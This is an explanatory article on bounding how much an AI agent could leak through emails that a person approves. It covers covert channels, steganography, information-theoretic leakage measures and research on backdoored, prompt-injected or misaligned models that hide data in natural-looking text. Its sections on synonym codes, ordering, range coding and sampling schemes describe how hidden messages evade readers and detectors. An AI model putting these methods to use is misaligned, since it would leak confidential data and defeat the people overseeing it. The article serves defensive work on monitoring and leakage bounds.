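# Bounding how much an AI agent can leak through messages that humans approve

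## How an approved message can carry a second one

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as reading files, looking things up and drafting messages. When the files are confidential, a natural safeguard is to have a person read and approve each message before the agent sends it. Approval stops an email that quotes a password or names a patient, but it does much less against an email with harmless content whose exact wording carries a second meaning. For example, if two people agree beforehand that "Best wishes" means yes and "Kind regards" means no, one can send the other an answer in a letter that a clerk would read and find nothing wrong with.

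An agent might write this way because an outsider planted instructions that steer it, because someone tampered with the model, or because training gave it aims its owners never intended. The cause hardly affects the calculation of how much can leak. Each case involves a sender (the agent that drafts the message), an approver (the person who lets it out) and a receiver (an outsider who sees it and may be able to decode it). Computer scientists and cryptographers studied versions of this arrangement decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

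### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson imagined a customer on a shared computer who gives data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The customer can prevent the service from reading anything beyond what it needs, but what it needs may still be confidential, and the service may pass it on to the service's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the "confinement problem". He also saw that a leak is worse than a wrong answer because the customer has the wrong answer as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

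Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude, such as a service writing the data into a file in its owner's directory. A bill can leak data more subtly, because the service calculates the amount and its owner has to receive a copy. Suppose the customer can judge a fair charge only to within about ten dollars. The service can then choose among 1,024 amounts, each a cent apart, to encode the answers to ten yes/no questions about the customer's data, since ten such answers have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. The customer pays because the bill looks plausible, and the owner works out the answers from the amount. Lampson reckoned that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

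Another entry on the list involves no document. A service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a program running alongside can detect the variation by watching the system's performance. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for cases like this one, where the medium isn't meant to transfer information at all, and classed the bill under "legitimate channels". Later usage is broader. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Lampson's setting to AI agents and counts the bill as a covert channel too. In this broader sense, a covert channel is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. This definition suits email better. A firm that writes "your order will arrive on Tuesday" means to convey a date, but doesn't mean to convey anything by choosing "arrive" over "come".

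Lampson proposed rules for closing such paths. For customers who found the rules too burdensome, he suggested accepting some leakage and bounding the channel's capacity. Schroeder de Witt also arrives at a capacity bound, but for a customer who can check only that a bill is roughly plausible and cannot inspect or replace the program that produces it. That customer's only guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. Someone who approves AI-written email is in much the same position.

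### The prisoners' problem

Lampson's customer only glances at a number, but in 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described a harder case in which the overseer reads every word. Two accomplices in widely separated cells must plan an escape, but they can communicate only through letters carried by the warden's trustees. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, but he insists on reading them in full. The prisoners accept his terms, but because they expect forgeries, they insist on a way to tell genuine letters from false ones.

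The prisoners can use the protection against forgery to send hidden information. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the smallest version. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted forms, and the warden's key decrypts both to the same text. The warden decrypts the letter, finds the text he expected and concludes that it hides nothing. But the receiver can tell the two forms apart, so he learns one yes or no from which one arrives. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it is in plain view but goes undetected. More generally, a subliminal channel is a covert channel inside messages that an overseer reads and lets through.

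The prisoner example represented a real negotiation. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would report only whether it held a missile, through an American monitoring station. Each report would bear a digital signature, a string of digits that proves where a message came from. A signer who can try random values until the signature contains a chosen pattern can hide ten bits in it, enough to single out one silo in 1,000. The Americans could have read every report and found it truthful while the signatures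 revealed where the missiles were.

Neither side ever used the scheme, but the hidden channels in signatures kept growing. Simmons puts the early ones at a couple of bits and the later ones at potentially a couple of hundred. To prevent this, *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a type of signature with no random part, which leaves the signer nothing to choose. Ordinary prose has no equivalent fix, because a writer can always say the same thing in many ways.

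### Steganography and encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, called the cover text, so that no one notices it. The word means "covered writing" in Greek, according to Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, which traces the practice to Herodotus's account of a warning written on wooden tablets under a layer of wax. Encryption alone is useless to the prisoners in Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, because the warden will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees any encrypted letter.

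The two methods work well together because encrypted text looks random. If a sender encrypts a message before hiding it, an approver who knows where to look finds only the sort of random variation that ordinary writing contains. Learning how a hiding scheme works therefore does not by itself expose the people who use it. Anderson accordingly assumes that the warden knows the method and that the prisoners' safety depends on a secret key.

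People who guard secrets have used the same device against leakers. Anderson repeats a story that Margaret Thatcher, angry about leaked cabinet papers in the 1980s, had her ministers' word processors encode each user's identity in the spacing between words. Elon Musk has described a similar trap at Tesla in 2008, in which every employee received an apparently identical email with a unique pattern of one or two spaces between sentences. The Intercept (2022) points out that Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk gives a different account of how the company found its leaker, so the trap may be a legend. Ten gaps between sentences, each one or two spaces wide, would still be enough to distinguish 1,024 employees, and nobody reading the email for its content would notice.

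Anderson divides overseers into passive wardens, who pass or block a message as it stands, and active wardens, who alter it. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. They shifted the hands of watches in the mail, deleted lovers' X's and rephrased telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" A person who clicks "approve" on an assistant's draft is a passive warden, and can stop a hidden message only by suspecting the draft and rejecting it.

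Language models have made it harder to detect hidden messages with statistical tests. The cryptographer Christian Cachin showed that perfect concealment requires an exact statistical model of the cover text, and nobody has such a model of a human writer. But a language model draws each word from probabilities that a computer can calculate. In 2023, Quanta Magazine reported on a method that uses these probabilities to produce messages that no statistical test can distinguish from innocent machine-written ones. An approver of AI-written mail therefore cannot rely on spotting a hidden message, which makes it more useful to know how large one could be.

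### Bits, entropy and capacity

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) provides the tools for that. It sets meaning aside and argues that what matters to the engineer is that the actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". This view fits a leak well because the approver judges what a text means, while the sender hides a message in the choice of one text from all those with an acceptable meaning.

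A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N. If a letter has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, such as "big" or "large", the sender can write 2^10 = 1,024 versions with the same meaning. If the sender and receiver have agreed which synonym in each pair stands for 0 and which for 1, the choice of synonyms carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

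Options are often not equally likely. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which outcome of a random source occurred, and Shannon's formula for it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. For two equally likely synonyms H is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. For a writer who uses "big" nine times in ten it is 0.47 bits, and ten such places together have an entropy of at most 4.7 bits. The difference matters to a sender who wants to stay hidden. Using "large" half the time gets all ten bits across but changes the habits of the writing, and Anderson warns that a warden may detect such a change. A sender who keeps to the old frequencies can pass no more than 4.7 bits.

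Mutual information is the average number of bits that seeing one variable reveals about another. It equals the uncertainty about the first variable beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the second:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

A letter leaks a secret only to the extent that its wording depends on that secret. Let X be ten random secret bits in the files and Y the finished letter. If the sender encodes all ten bits in its choice of synonyms, reading the letter reduces the receiver's uncertainty from ten bits to zero, so the mutual information between X and Y is 10 bits. It is zero if the sender chooses synonyms without regard to the secret, no matter how much the wording varies.

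Errors in transmission lower the figure by more than the share of digits that are wrong. Shannon considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Its true rate is 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The same calculation works for the letter. If a secretary retypes it and swaps each of the ten synonyms for its partner with a probability of one in ten, 5.3 of the ten bits survive. If that probability is one half, no bits survive.

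The approver does not know what code the sender and receiver have agreed on, so a limit has to hold for every code. Channel capacity is the most bits per use that any code can carry reliably through a channel. Formally, it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can achieve. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and that above capacity no code does. If each letter is one use of the channel, the capacity is ten bits when the letter arrives untouched and 5.3 when the careless secretary retypes it. A single retyped letter would leave the receiver unsure of the message, but over thousands of letters a good code could average close to 5.3 bits each with very few errors. Lampson pointed out that a program with any effect on something outsiders can observe, however faint, can leak data reliably by using a suitable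 code, though perhaps very slowly.

### Twenty emails a day

Suppose an assistant has access to a company's confidential files. It drafts 20 emails a day to people outside the company, and one person reads and approves them all. Each email is about 200 words long, which is about 1.2 KB of text or 270 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A day's emails total about 4,000 words, 24 KB or 5,400 tokens. The files contain a 256-bit cryptographic key, a string of 256 random zeros and ones that protects the company's systems. They also contain many yes/no facts about customers, such as whether a customer is behind on a loan or has a certain diagnosis.

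If each email carried ten hidden bits, like the letter with ten synonyms, the agent would leak 200 bits per day and finish sending the key in the sixth email of the second day. At one bit per email, the key would take 13 days. A yes-or-no fact about a customer, such as whether they have a diagnosis, takes one bit when both answers are equally likely, so 200 bits cover 200 customers. When only one customer in a hundred has the diagnosis, the entropy per customer is 0.08 bits, and an efficient code could report on nearly 2,500 customers in the same 200 bits. Sometimes leaking a fact about one customer is enough, since, as Schroeder de Witt stresses, a single well-chosen bit can cause most of the harm.

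A leakage bound is a number of bits per day that the leak through approved emails cannot exceed under stated assumptions. Ten bits per email is not a bound, because it counts only the synonyms that somebody thought to list. The assistant can also encode bits by reordering two paragraphs, dropping a pleasantry, or choosing which of two equally suitable products to recommend, and the approver would let all of those versions through.

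## Deciding what the bound must cover

Before calculating a leakage bound, someone must decide who controls the sender, what the receiver knows, which of the agent's choices count, and how to measure leakage. Two people who decide differently can correctly calculate very different bounds for the same 20 emails a day.

### Who controls the sender

One possible sender is a sound model that follows instructions an outsider has planted in something it reads. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, says such instructions can hide in web pages, documents, tool results and add-ons. Metere's attacker decides what the agent tries to send and when, and knows how the company checks outgoing messages, but cannot change the checks. In the email case, the instructions could arrive in a customer's message. Anyone who keeps a record of what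 the model read can search it for the instructions. Unless the model can run a program, it also has to do the encoding itself, so its skill limits the leak.

An attacker who tampers with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, doesn't need to plant instructions later. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) trained models to hide confidential information from their input in natural-looking text. The models transmitted 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy on prompts not used in training, and a majority vote across three outputs raised this to over 97%. If a 200-word email can carry 32 bits, eight emails would hold the 256-bit key. Sending every part three times would take 24 emails, or just over a day. A better method might leak more, so these figures cannot serve as a bound.

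A misaligned model has aims its owners never intended, and it may not have agreed on a code with anyone beforehand. Its most obvious accomplice is another copy of itself, which could arrive at the same code independently. It might also behave well for months before it has something worth sending, so a clean record is weak evidence that it will not leak.

An attacker can also compromise the server that runs the model without changing the model itself. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, treat this case as a formal game in which an attacker tries to smuggle a model's weights past a warden. The attacker can alter every output before it leaves and can use any encoding program, so the model's own skill at hiding data no longer limits the leak. But the owner can run the same model on the same input on a clean machine to see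 what it should have written. This check doesn't catch tampered weights or planted instructions, because the clean machine would reproduce the hidden message. Rinberg and colleagues therefore exclude models that reveal their weights as intended behavior.

These differences matter most to someone who wants a low ceiling. A ceiling based on counting every message that could go out holds for all four senders, because it doesn't depend on why the sender chose a particular message. A lower ceiling based on tests of how well the model hides messages fails if the server does the encoding. One based on re-running the model holds only if the model and its instructions are sound. A company that cannot rule out any of the four senders has to start from the ceiling based on counting.

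### What the receiver knows

The receiver may share a secret key with the sender. An attacker could include the key in the planted instructions or train it into the weights. A receiver who also has a copy of the model can calculate how likely each next word was, which allows much denser codes. According to Rinberg and colleagues, such codes can carry almost as many bits as the entropy of the text, provided the text arrives unchanged.

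Watermarking marks a text so that someone can later check where it came from. The detector usually has only a small key, and the mark is supposed to survive editing. Even the densest schemes carry only about one bit for every 128 bits of entropy. A bound that assumed a receiver with only a small key could therefore be about a hundred times too low if the receiver had the model and the company sent the text unedited.

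A receiver with no key, no copy of the model and no prior agreement with the sender has to guess the code from common knowledge. The sender could choose an obvious code, such as the first letter of each sentence, but an approver might notice it too. The receiver's lack of information probably makes the leak smaller, though nobody can say by how much without knowing which codes both sender and receiver would think of. It is safer to assume that the receiver knows the code, has the model and lacks only the secret.

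The company can tighten the bound by limiting what the receiver knows. A language model's random choices start from a number called a seed, and Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits for a receiver who does not know it. To use those limits, the company must choose the seed itself and keep it private. If each customer sees only one email, the most that could leak to any one receiver falls from 20 emails' worth to one. The company can rely on this only if it is sure that no outsider can read several customers' mail.

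The receiver may also be able to reply. Replies do not raise the ceiling for a given number of emails, because each email is still a choice from the same set of texts. They do make the ceiling easier to reach, because the receiver can report which parts arrived garbled and the sender can repeat only those. The receiver can also ask for the one fact it wants, which makes each bit more useful.

More seriously, replies can increase the number and size of the messages. Rinberg and colleagues assume that outsiders control the content and number of their queries. An outsider could send the email assistant open-ended questions that call for long answers. A bound can assume 20 emails a day only if the mail system enforces that limit.

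### Which choices can carry a message

The sender can choose the visible text's wording, content, order, length, and layout. Metere gives the capacity of ordering N distinguishable items as log₂(N!) bits, because they can appear in N! orders. The order of ten recommended products can therefore carry 21.8 bits, compared with 10 bits for ten choices between two synonyms. A count of every text that could go out already includes all these choices, so adding a separate allowance for length or layout would count the same differences twice.

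Two drafts can look identical to the approver and still carry different messages, because some characters have no width and some letters from different alphabets look the same. Either the count has to cover the exact data that leaves the company, or the mail system has to convert every draft to a standard form first. Links and reference numbers can also hide data, because people expect them to look random. In base64, a common way of writing data as text, each character carries up to six bits, so a 43-character code in a link could hold the whole 256-bit key.

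Attachments can carry far more information than text. An uncompressed image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million color values. Changing each by at most one step, which nobody would see, could hide three million bits, enough for more than 11,000 keys. Even an image with no hidden detail can carry information in its overall brightness. Metere proposes forcing brightness to one of eight levels, which still leaves up to three bits per image. A company that allows attachments needs a separate bound for them, probably much larger than the one for text.

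The sender may also control things that an approver would not see by reading a draft. If the assistant chooses which 20 of 1,000 customers to write to, and the receiver can see the whole list, the choice carries about 138 bits. If it also chooses the minute at which each email leaves during an eight-hour day, each email has 480 possible sending times. That adds 8.9 bits per email, or 178 bits a day for all 20. These choices are separate from the text, so the numbers of options multiply and the bits add. For example, an email with 1,024 possible texts and 480 possible sending times has 491,520 combinations, which carry 10 + 8.9 = 18.9 bits.

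An agent can also leak information by choosing whether to send a message at all. Metere points out that this choice can always carry one bit, and therefore aims for a low capacity instead of proof that nothing can leak. A bound on text also leaves out every other route from a computer. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described agents that were told to exchange data between isolated tasks and did so through hardware they shared.

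### How to measure the leak

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when there is a slight chance that the whole secret leaks. Geoffrey Smith demonstrated this in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) with two programs that handle a secret whose values are all equally likely. The example works for secrets of many sizes, including a 256-bit key.

An all-or-nothing program checks whether the last three bits of the key are all zero. If they are, which happens one time in eight, it outputs the whole key. Otherwise it outputs the number 1. A fixed-part program always outputs only the last 33 bits of the key.

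Neither program makes random choices, so the mutual information between the key and the output equals the entropy of the output. For the fixed-part program this is 33 bits. The all-or-nothing program outputs the number 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes 7/8 × log₂(8/7) = 0.17 bits. Otherwise it outputs one of 2^253 keys, each with an overall probability of 2^−256. Together these contribute 1/8 × 256 = 32 bits. The total is 32.17 bits, slightly less than for the fixed-part program.

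By this measure, the all-or-nothing program is safer, but anyone who sees its output can name the whole key about one time in eight. The fixed-part program leaves 223 digits unknown, so a single guess has one chance in 2^223, or about one in 10^67, of being right.

Smith proposed starting from the chance of a correct guess instead. Let X be the secret and Y the message. Before seeing the message, the receiver's best guess is the most likely secret, and its chance of being right is

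V(X) = maxₓ p(x).

After seeing the message, the receiver picks the secret that is most likely given that message. Averaged over all messages, the chance of being right is

V(X | Y) = Σᵧ p(y) maxₓ p(x | y).

Min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and min-entropy leakage is the amount by which the message reduces it:

L(X → Y) = log₂ [V(X | Y) / V(X)].

Min-entropy leakage is the number of times the message doubles the receiver's chance of guessing the secret. The all-or-nothing program raises that chance from 2^−256 to about 2^−3, which is 253 doublings. The fixed-part program raises it from 2^−256 to 2^−223, which is 33 doublings.

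| | All-or-nothing program | Fixed-part program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 32.17 bits | 33 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^223 |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 253 bits | 33 bits |

Min-entropy leakage is a good measure for keys and passwords, where one correct guess is enough to cause harm. It works poorly for rare facts about people. If one customer in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, a receiver who always guesses "no" is right 99% of the time before reading any messages. Revealing the truth raises that only to 100%, so the min-entropy leakage is just 0.01 bits per customer, compared with 0.08 bits of mutual information. Mutual information is the better measure for a large collection of such facts, where harm grows with the amount leaked.

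The number of guesses also matters. Smith describes a third program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the key. Its min-entropy leakage is also 253 bits, but a receiver who can try eight keys is certain to find the right one. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the receiver knows when it has the whole key and can wait until then to guess. Smith concedes that one number cannot capture all these situations. A receiver with m guesses succeeds at most m times as often as a receiver with one, so someone who knows how many guesses a system allows can adjust for them.

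A ceiling that comes from counting messages avoids the choice between the two measures. If N different messages are possible, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the message, which is at most log₂ N. For min-entropy leakage, the definition of V(X | Y) can be rewritten as

V(X | Y) = Σᵧ maxₓ p(x) p(y | x).

Each of the N terms in the sum is at most V(X), so the message can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most N. The leakage is again at most log₂ N.

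The choice of measure matters once a company claims that a defense has brought the leak below the count. Suppose a filter destroys a hidden copy of the key seven times in eight and otherwise lets it through intact. Mutual information falls by almost seven eighths, but the receiver still gets the whole key one time in eight.

Adding up the bits from successive emails also gives a valid ceiling, but it can be far too high. Smith compares two kinds of yes-or-no question about a secret number, each of which leaks at most one bit. Twenty well-chosen questions of the form "Is it larger than this?" can leak 20 bits. Twenty questions of the form "Is it exactly this?" leak at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, because there are only 21 possible outcomes (one of the 20 guesses is right, or none is).

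Both measures assume a receiver with unlimited computing power, while alternatives such as usable information and the steganographic gap depend on what particular receivers can extract. A bound that must hold for an unknown receiver cannot rely on the receiver's limitations.

### A specification for the email assistant

Rinberg and colleagues list the conditions on which their limits depend. Among other things, they assume that the attacker has no side channels such as timing, that the checking code runs as specified, that nobody can alter the log without leaving a trace, and that no message leaves without a matching query. With this list, the security team can test each condition separately and know to recalculate the bound if one fails.

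The specification below does the same for the assistant that sends 20 emails a day. It assumes a strong sender and receiver, and has the mail system remove as many of the sender's choices as it can.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Secrets | A 256-bit key, with every value equally likely, and yes/no facts about customers |
| Sender | Any of the four kinds; it has read all the files, controls every draft and knows how the approver decides |
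| Receiver | Shares a key with the sender, has a copy of the model, reads all 20 emails and can write to the assistant |
| Volume | The mail system sends at most 20 emails a day, each with at most 270 tokens (about 200 words), including the subject line |
| Choices that count | Every difference in the visible text, including wording, content, order, length and layout |
| Invisible characters | The mail system converts each draft to plain text with a fixed set of characters before the approver reads it |
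| Attachments and links | The mail system allows none |
| Recipients | An employee chooses which 20 incoming messages to answer, without help from the assistant |
| Timing | The mail system sends all the replies at 5 p.m., in the order in which the incoming messages arrived |
| Missing or rejected drafts | The customer receives a fixed reply, which counts as one more possible text |
| Trusted parts | The approver, the mail system and the log of everything sent |
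| Outside the bound | Shared hardware, web searches, the agent's other tools and leaks by employees |
| Measure | Min-entropy leakage with one guess for the key; mutual information for the customer facts |
| Period | One day, with a running total for as long as the key stays in use |

The fixed reply limits what the assistant can signal by drafting nothing, or by writing something so poor that the approver rejects it. Both tactics produce the same text, so together they add one option to the count. The bound doesn't cover web searches, because a search query can carry data to an outsider without going through the approver. The company has to block or limit searches separately.

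Under these conditions, the approved emails can leak at most 20 × log₂ N bits a day, where N is the largest number of different texts, including the fixed reply, that could go out in answer to one incoming message.

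## The most a message could hide

To calculate the limit of 20 × log₂ N bits a day, the company needs a value for N. The N texts are the fixed reply plus the approvable set, which is every text the approver would let out in a given situation. Nobody can list the approvable set for a 200-word email, but an upper bound on its size is easy to calculate. A typical language model chooses each token from about 100,000, so there are about 100,000^270 possible emails of at most 270 tokens. A choice among them carries 270 × log₂ 100,000, or about 4,485 bits, which is enough for 17 copies of the 256-bit key in one email.

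Nearly all of those emails are gibberish that no human would approve, so the true log₂ N is lower. Papers on hidden messages usually give much lower figures, a few bits per token. Most of those figures assume the sender is trying to pass a statistical test as well as a reading, which leaves it far less freedom.

### Two ceilings

Suppose an overseer knows how likely an honest model is to write each possible email, and can compare the assistant's emails with those probabilities. To be sure of passing any such test, the sender has to produce each text exactly as often as the honest model would. Let C be an honest email, S the email that the sender produces, M the hidden message and K the key that sender and receiver share. The number of bits that the email reveals to a receiver who has the key is

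I(M; S | K) ≤ H(S | K) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

The first step holds because an email cannot reveal more bits than it takes to identify it. The second holds because having the key cannot increase the receiver's average uncertainty about the email. The last holds because the sender sends each email as often as an honest model would. A statistically undetectable message therefore cannot exceed the entropy ceiling H(C), which is the entropy of the model's normal output.

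A sender that needs only the approver's consent can ignore the honest frequencies and use all N approvable texts equally often, which carries log₂ N bits. This is the approvable-set ceiling. An identity in Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, connects the two. If the approver would pass everything the model normally writes, then

log₂ N = H(C) + D(C ‖ U),

where U stands for a writer who uses all N texts equally often, and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Relative entropy is never negative, so the approvable-set ceiling is never the lower of the two. In the letter with ten choices between "big" and "large", the approvable-set ceiling is 10 bits. The entropy ceiling is 4.7 bits for a writer who prefers "big" nine times in ten, and the relative entropy is the remaining 5.3 bits.

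The ceilings are equal only when an honest writer has no preference among the possible messages. Cachin gives the example of a sender who has a set of digital images that look identical to the eye and always sends one at random, whether or not there is anything to hide. But email writers, human or machine, strongly prefer some phrasings to others.

The ceiling set by the number of texts limits both min-entropy leakage and mutual information, but the entropy ceiling limits only mutual information because it is an average. An honest model sometimes writes an unusually improbable email, and a sender can hide more than the average number of bits in one of those without changing how often each email appears.

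### What makes a message undetectable

Cachin's definition of secure steganography, first presented in 1998, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations for what he sees. Either the prisoner sent ordinary cover text, with probabilities P_C, or text with something hidden in it, with probabilities P_S. The definition measures the difference between them by the relative entropy

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(c) log₂ [P_C(c) / P_S(c)],

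where the sum runs over every possible text c. A scheme is ε-secure if this quantity is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. With a perfectly secure scheme the warden can do no better than guess, however much computing power he has.

For other values, Cachin derives a limit on how well any test can work. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^−ε. If ε is 0.1 bits, that probability is at least 93%.

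Small differences from a writer's usual word frequencies become easier to detect over many messages. Suppose a writer prefers "big" to "large", and a sender writing in their place uses the two equally often. The relative entropy is 0.53 bits per word, or 5.3 bits per letter containing ten such words. Over a long series of letters, if the warden uses the best test with a fixed rate of false alarms, each further letter divides the chance of missing the sender by about 2^5.3, or 40. By ignoring the old frequencies, the sender gains 5.3 bits per letter but gives the warden 5.3 bits of evidence. Even at a relative entropy of 0.1 bits per email, sending 20 emails a day would divide the warden's chance of missing the sender by about four every day. A sender trying to stay hidden for months has to stay very close to the entropy ceiling or below it.

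Cachin also proved that a sender can get arbitrarily close to that ceiling in an idealized case. If the cover text consists of n independent samples from a source with entropy H, a scheme can hide up to nH bits while keeping the relative entropy per sample as small as one likes, if n is large enough. The proof relies on the fact that good data compression turns ordinary data into a string that looks almost random. An encrypted message looks random too, so it can replace that string.

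The definition is useful only if it starts from a realistic description of honest messages. A string of random digits counts as perfectly secure if honest messages are also random digits, but, as Cachin remarks, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". An office approver similarly judges whether an email looks like normal business, without knowing any probabilities. The entropy ceiling therefore applies to the email assistant only if something other than the approver checks message frequencies.

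### Hiding without knowing the probabilities

Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) asked instead what a sender can hide from a warden who can run only efficient tests. Their sender does not know the probabilities of the cover text and can only draw samples of what an honest writer might say next.

Their result depends on min-entropy, calculated here from the probability of the most likely text instead of the most likely secret. In the letter with ten synonyms, the most likely version uses "big" every time. Its probability is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the min-entropy is 1.5 bits, compared with an entropy of 4.7 bits. Min-entropy is the more cautious figure because it measures how much choice remains even when the writer produces the most predictable text.

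Hopper and colleagues proved that undetectable hiding is possible in any source where each block, such as a sentence or an email, has more than one bit of min-entropy. The proof assumes, as does much of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. To hide a bit, the sender draws a sample block and checks whether it stands for that bit under a secret code. If it doesn't, the sender draws a second block and uses it whether or not it matches. This sends the wrong bit up to about three times in eight, so the sender adds an error-correcting code. The scheme carries one bit per block before error correction.

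A later paper, *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008), raised the rate to nearly the whole min-entropy. Its scheme hides w bits in each document, for any w below the min-entropy h, with an error probability of 2^−(h−w). If w is ten bits below h, one document in 1,024 fails. But the sender has to draw about 2^w samples per document, because only about one sample in 2^w encodes the right w bits.

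No scheme of this kind can do much better. Dedić and colleagues proved that a sender that knows nothing about the source except its entropy needs at least 2^w/(2e) samples, or about 2^w/5.4, as security and reliability approach perfection. To hide 10 bits in an email, the sender would need about 1,000 drafts with their scheme and at least about 190 with any other. For 20 bits, the numbers are about a million and 190,000. Hiding the whole 256-bit key in one email this way is impossible in practice.

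The sender needs far less sampling if it can redraw small pieces of a message. Suppose an email has ten sentences, each with comfortably more than two bits of min-entropy. Hiding two bits in a sentence takes about four drafts of that sentence, so the sender can hide the same 20 bits with about 40 sentence drafts instead of a million drafts of the whole email. A company cannot rely on the amount of sampling required to limit leaks unless it also controls how the sender draws its samples.

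### Sharing a language model

A sender that can calculate the probability of every next token does not have to search for a suitable draft. If the receiver has the same model, the sender can use nearly all of the entropy to hide a message. The possible next tokens can be laid out as segments of a line from 0 to 1, each as long as the token's probability. A computer normally picks a random point on the line and chooses the token whose segment contains it. The sender can instead use an encrypted message to determine the point. Because encrypted text looks random, each token still appears with its usual probability.

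The receiver draws the same segments and sees which token came out. A token with probability 1/8 shows that the point lies in a particular eighth of the line, which reveals three bits. In general, a token with probability p reveals log₂(1/p) bits. Each later token narrows the remaining segment in the same way until only one message fits. The average of log₂(1/p) over all the tokens is the entropy, so the method uses almost all of the text's capacity.

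This is the idea behind range coding, a data compression method from 1979. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) adapted it to hide messages. They found that the plain version slightly distorts the probabilities and reuses the same randomness, which could help a detector. Their version adds fresh randomness from a shared key at every token, and they prove that it leaves each token's probability unchanged.

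Minimum entropy coupling reaches the same ceiling from another direction. The sender has to pair messages with texts in such a way that the texts keep their usual frequencies. Such a pairing is called a coupling. The information that gets through is

I(M; S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M, S).

The entropies of the message, H(M), and the text, H(S), are fixed, so the most information gets through when their joint entropy, H(M, S), is as small as possible. According to Yan and Murawaki, Schroeder de Witt and others showed in 2023 that finding the most efficient perfectly secure scheme amounts to finding the coupling, or joint distribution of M and S, that minimizes H(M, S).

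Suppose an agent hides a one-bit message in the choice between "big" and "large", and the text must contain "big" 90% of the time. The best coupling always sends "big" for a 0. For a 1, it sends "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20% of the time, so "large" appears 10% of the time overall, as required. A receiver who sees "large" knows that the bit is 1, but learns little from seeing "big". On average, 0.11 bits get through, well short of the word's entropy of 0.47 bits. Spreading a longer message over many words closes most of the gap, because the message can then determine nearly every choice of word.

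Even with a shared model, the receiver may fail to decode the message, because the receiver sees only text, and the same text can come from different tokens. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "mistrust", which can be one token or two, "mis" and "trust". A receiver who splits the word differently from the sender calculates the wrong probabilities from there on and loses the rest of the message. An earlier remedy reduced capacity wherever such an ambiguity arose. Feng and colleagues recovered much of the lost capacity, raising the hiding rate by more than 160% in some English tests with Llama 3 and by 25% in Chinese tests with Qwen 2.5.

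This ambiguity can make an upper limit based on tokens somewhat too high, but not too low. The tokens determine the text, so the entropy of the visible text cannot exceed the entropy of the tokens.

Small differences in hardware can also cause the receiver to decode a message incorrectly, because two computers running the same model may round its probabilities differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 hiding methods and lists both problems among the open challenges. Neither problem reduces the most a message could hide, since a careful sender and receiver could agree on the hardware and settings beforehand.

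### Measured rates

Yan and Murawaki tested range coding on three models. Each model continued 1,000 ten-word openings from web pages while hiding a random 128-bit message. The models chose from their full vocabularies at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. The method hid 5.93 bits per token with GPT-2, 4.70 with OPT-1.3b and 3.57 with Llama-2-7b, about 100% of the entropy in each case.

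Other methods came close. On Llama-2-7b, the 2023 coupling method reached 72% of the entropy and a 2025 method called SparSamp reached 98%. Both leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Detectors that Yan and Murawaki trained to tell texts with hidden messages from normal output were right between 47% and 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, and human readers did no better. Hiding 256 bits, the length of the company's key, took only 1.8 seconds with Llama-2-7b.

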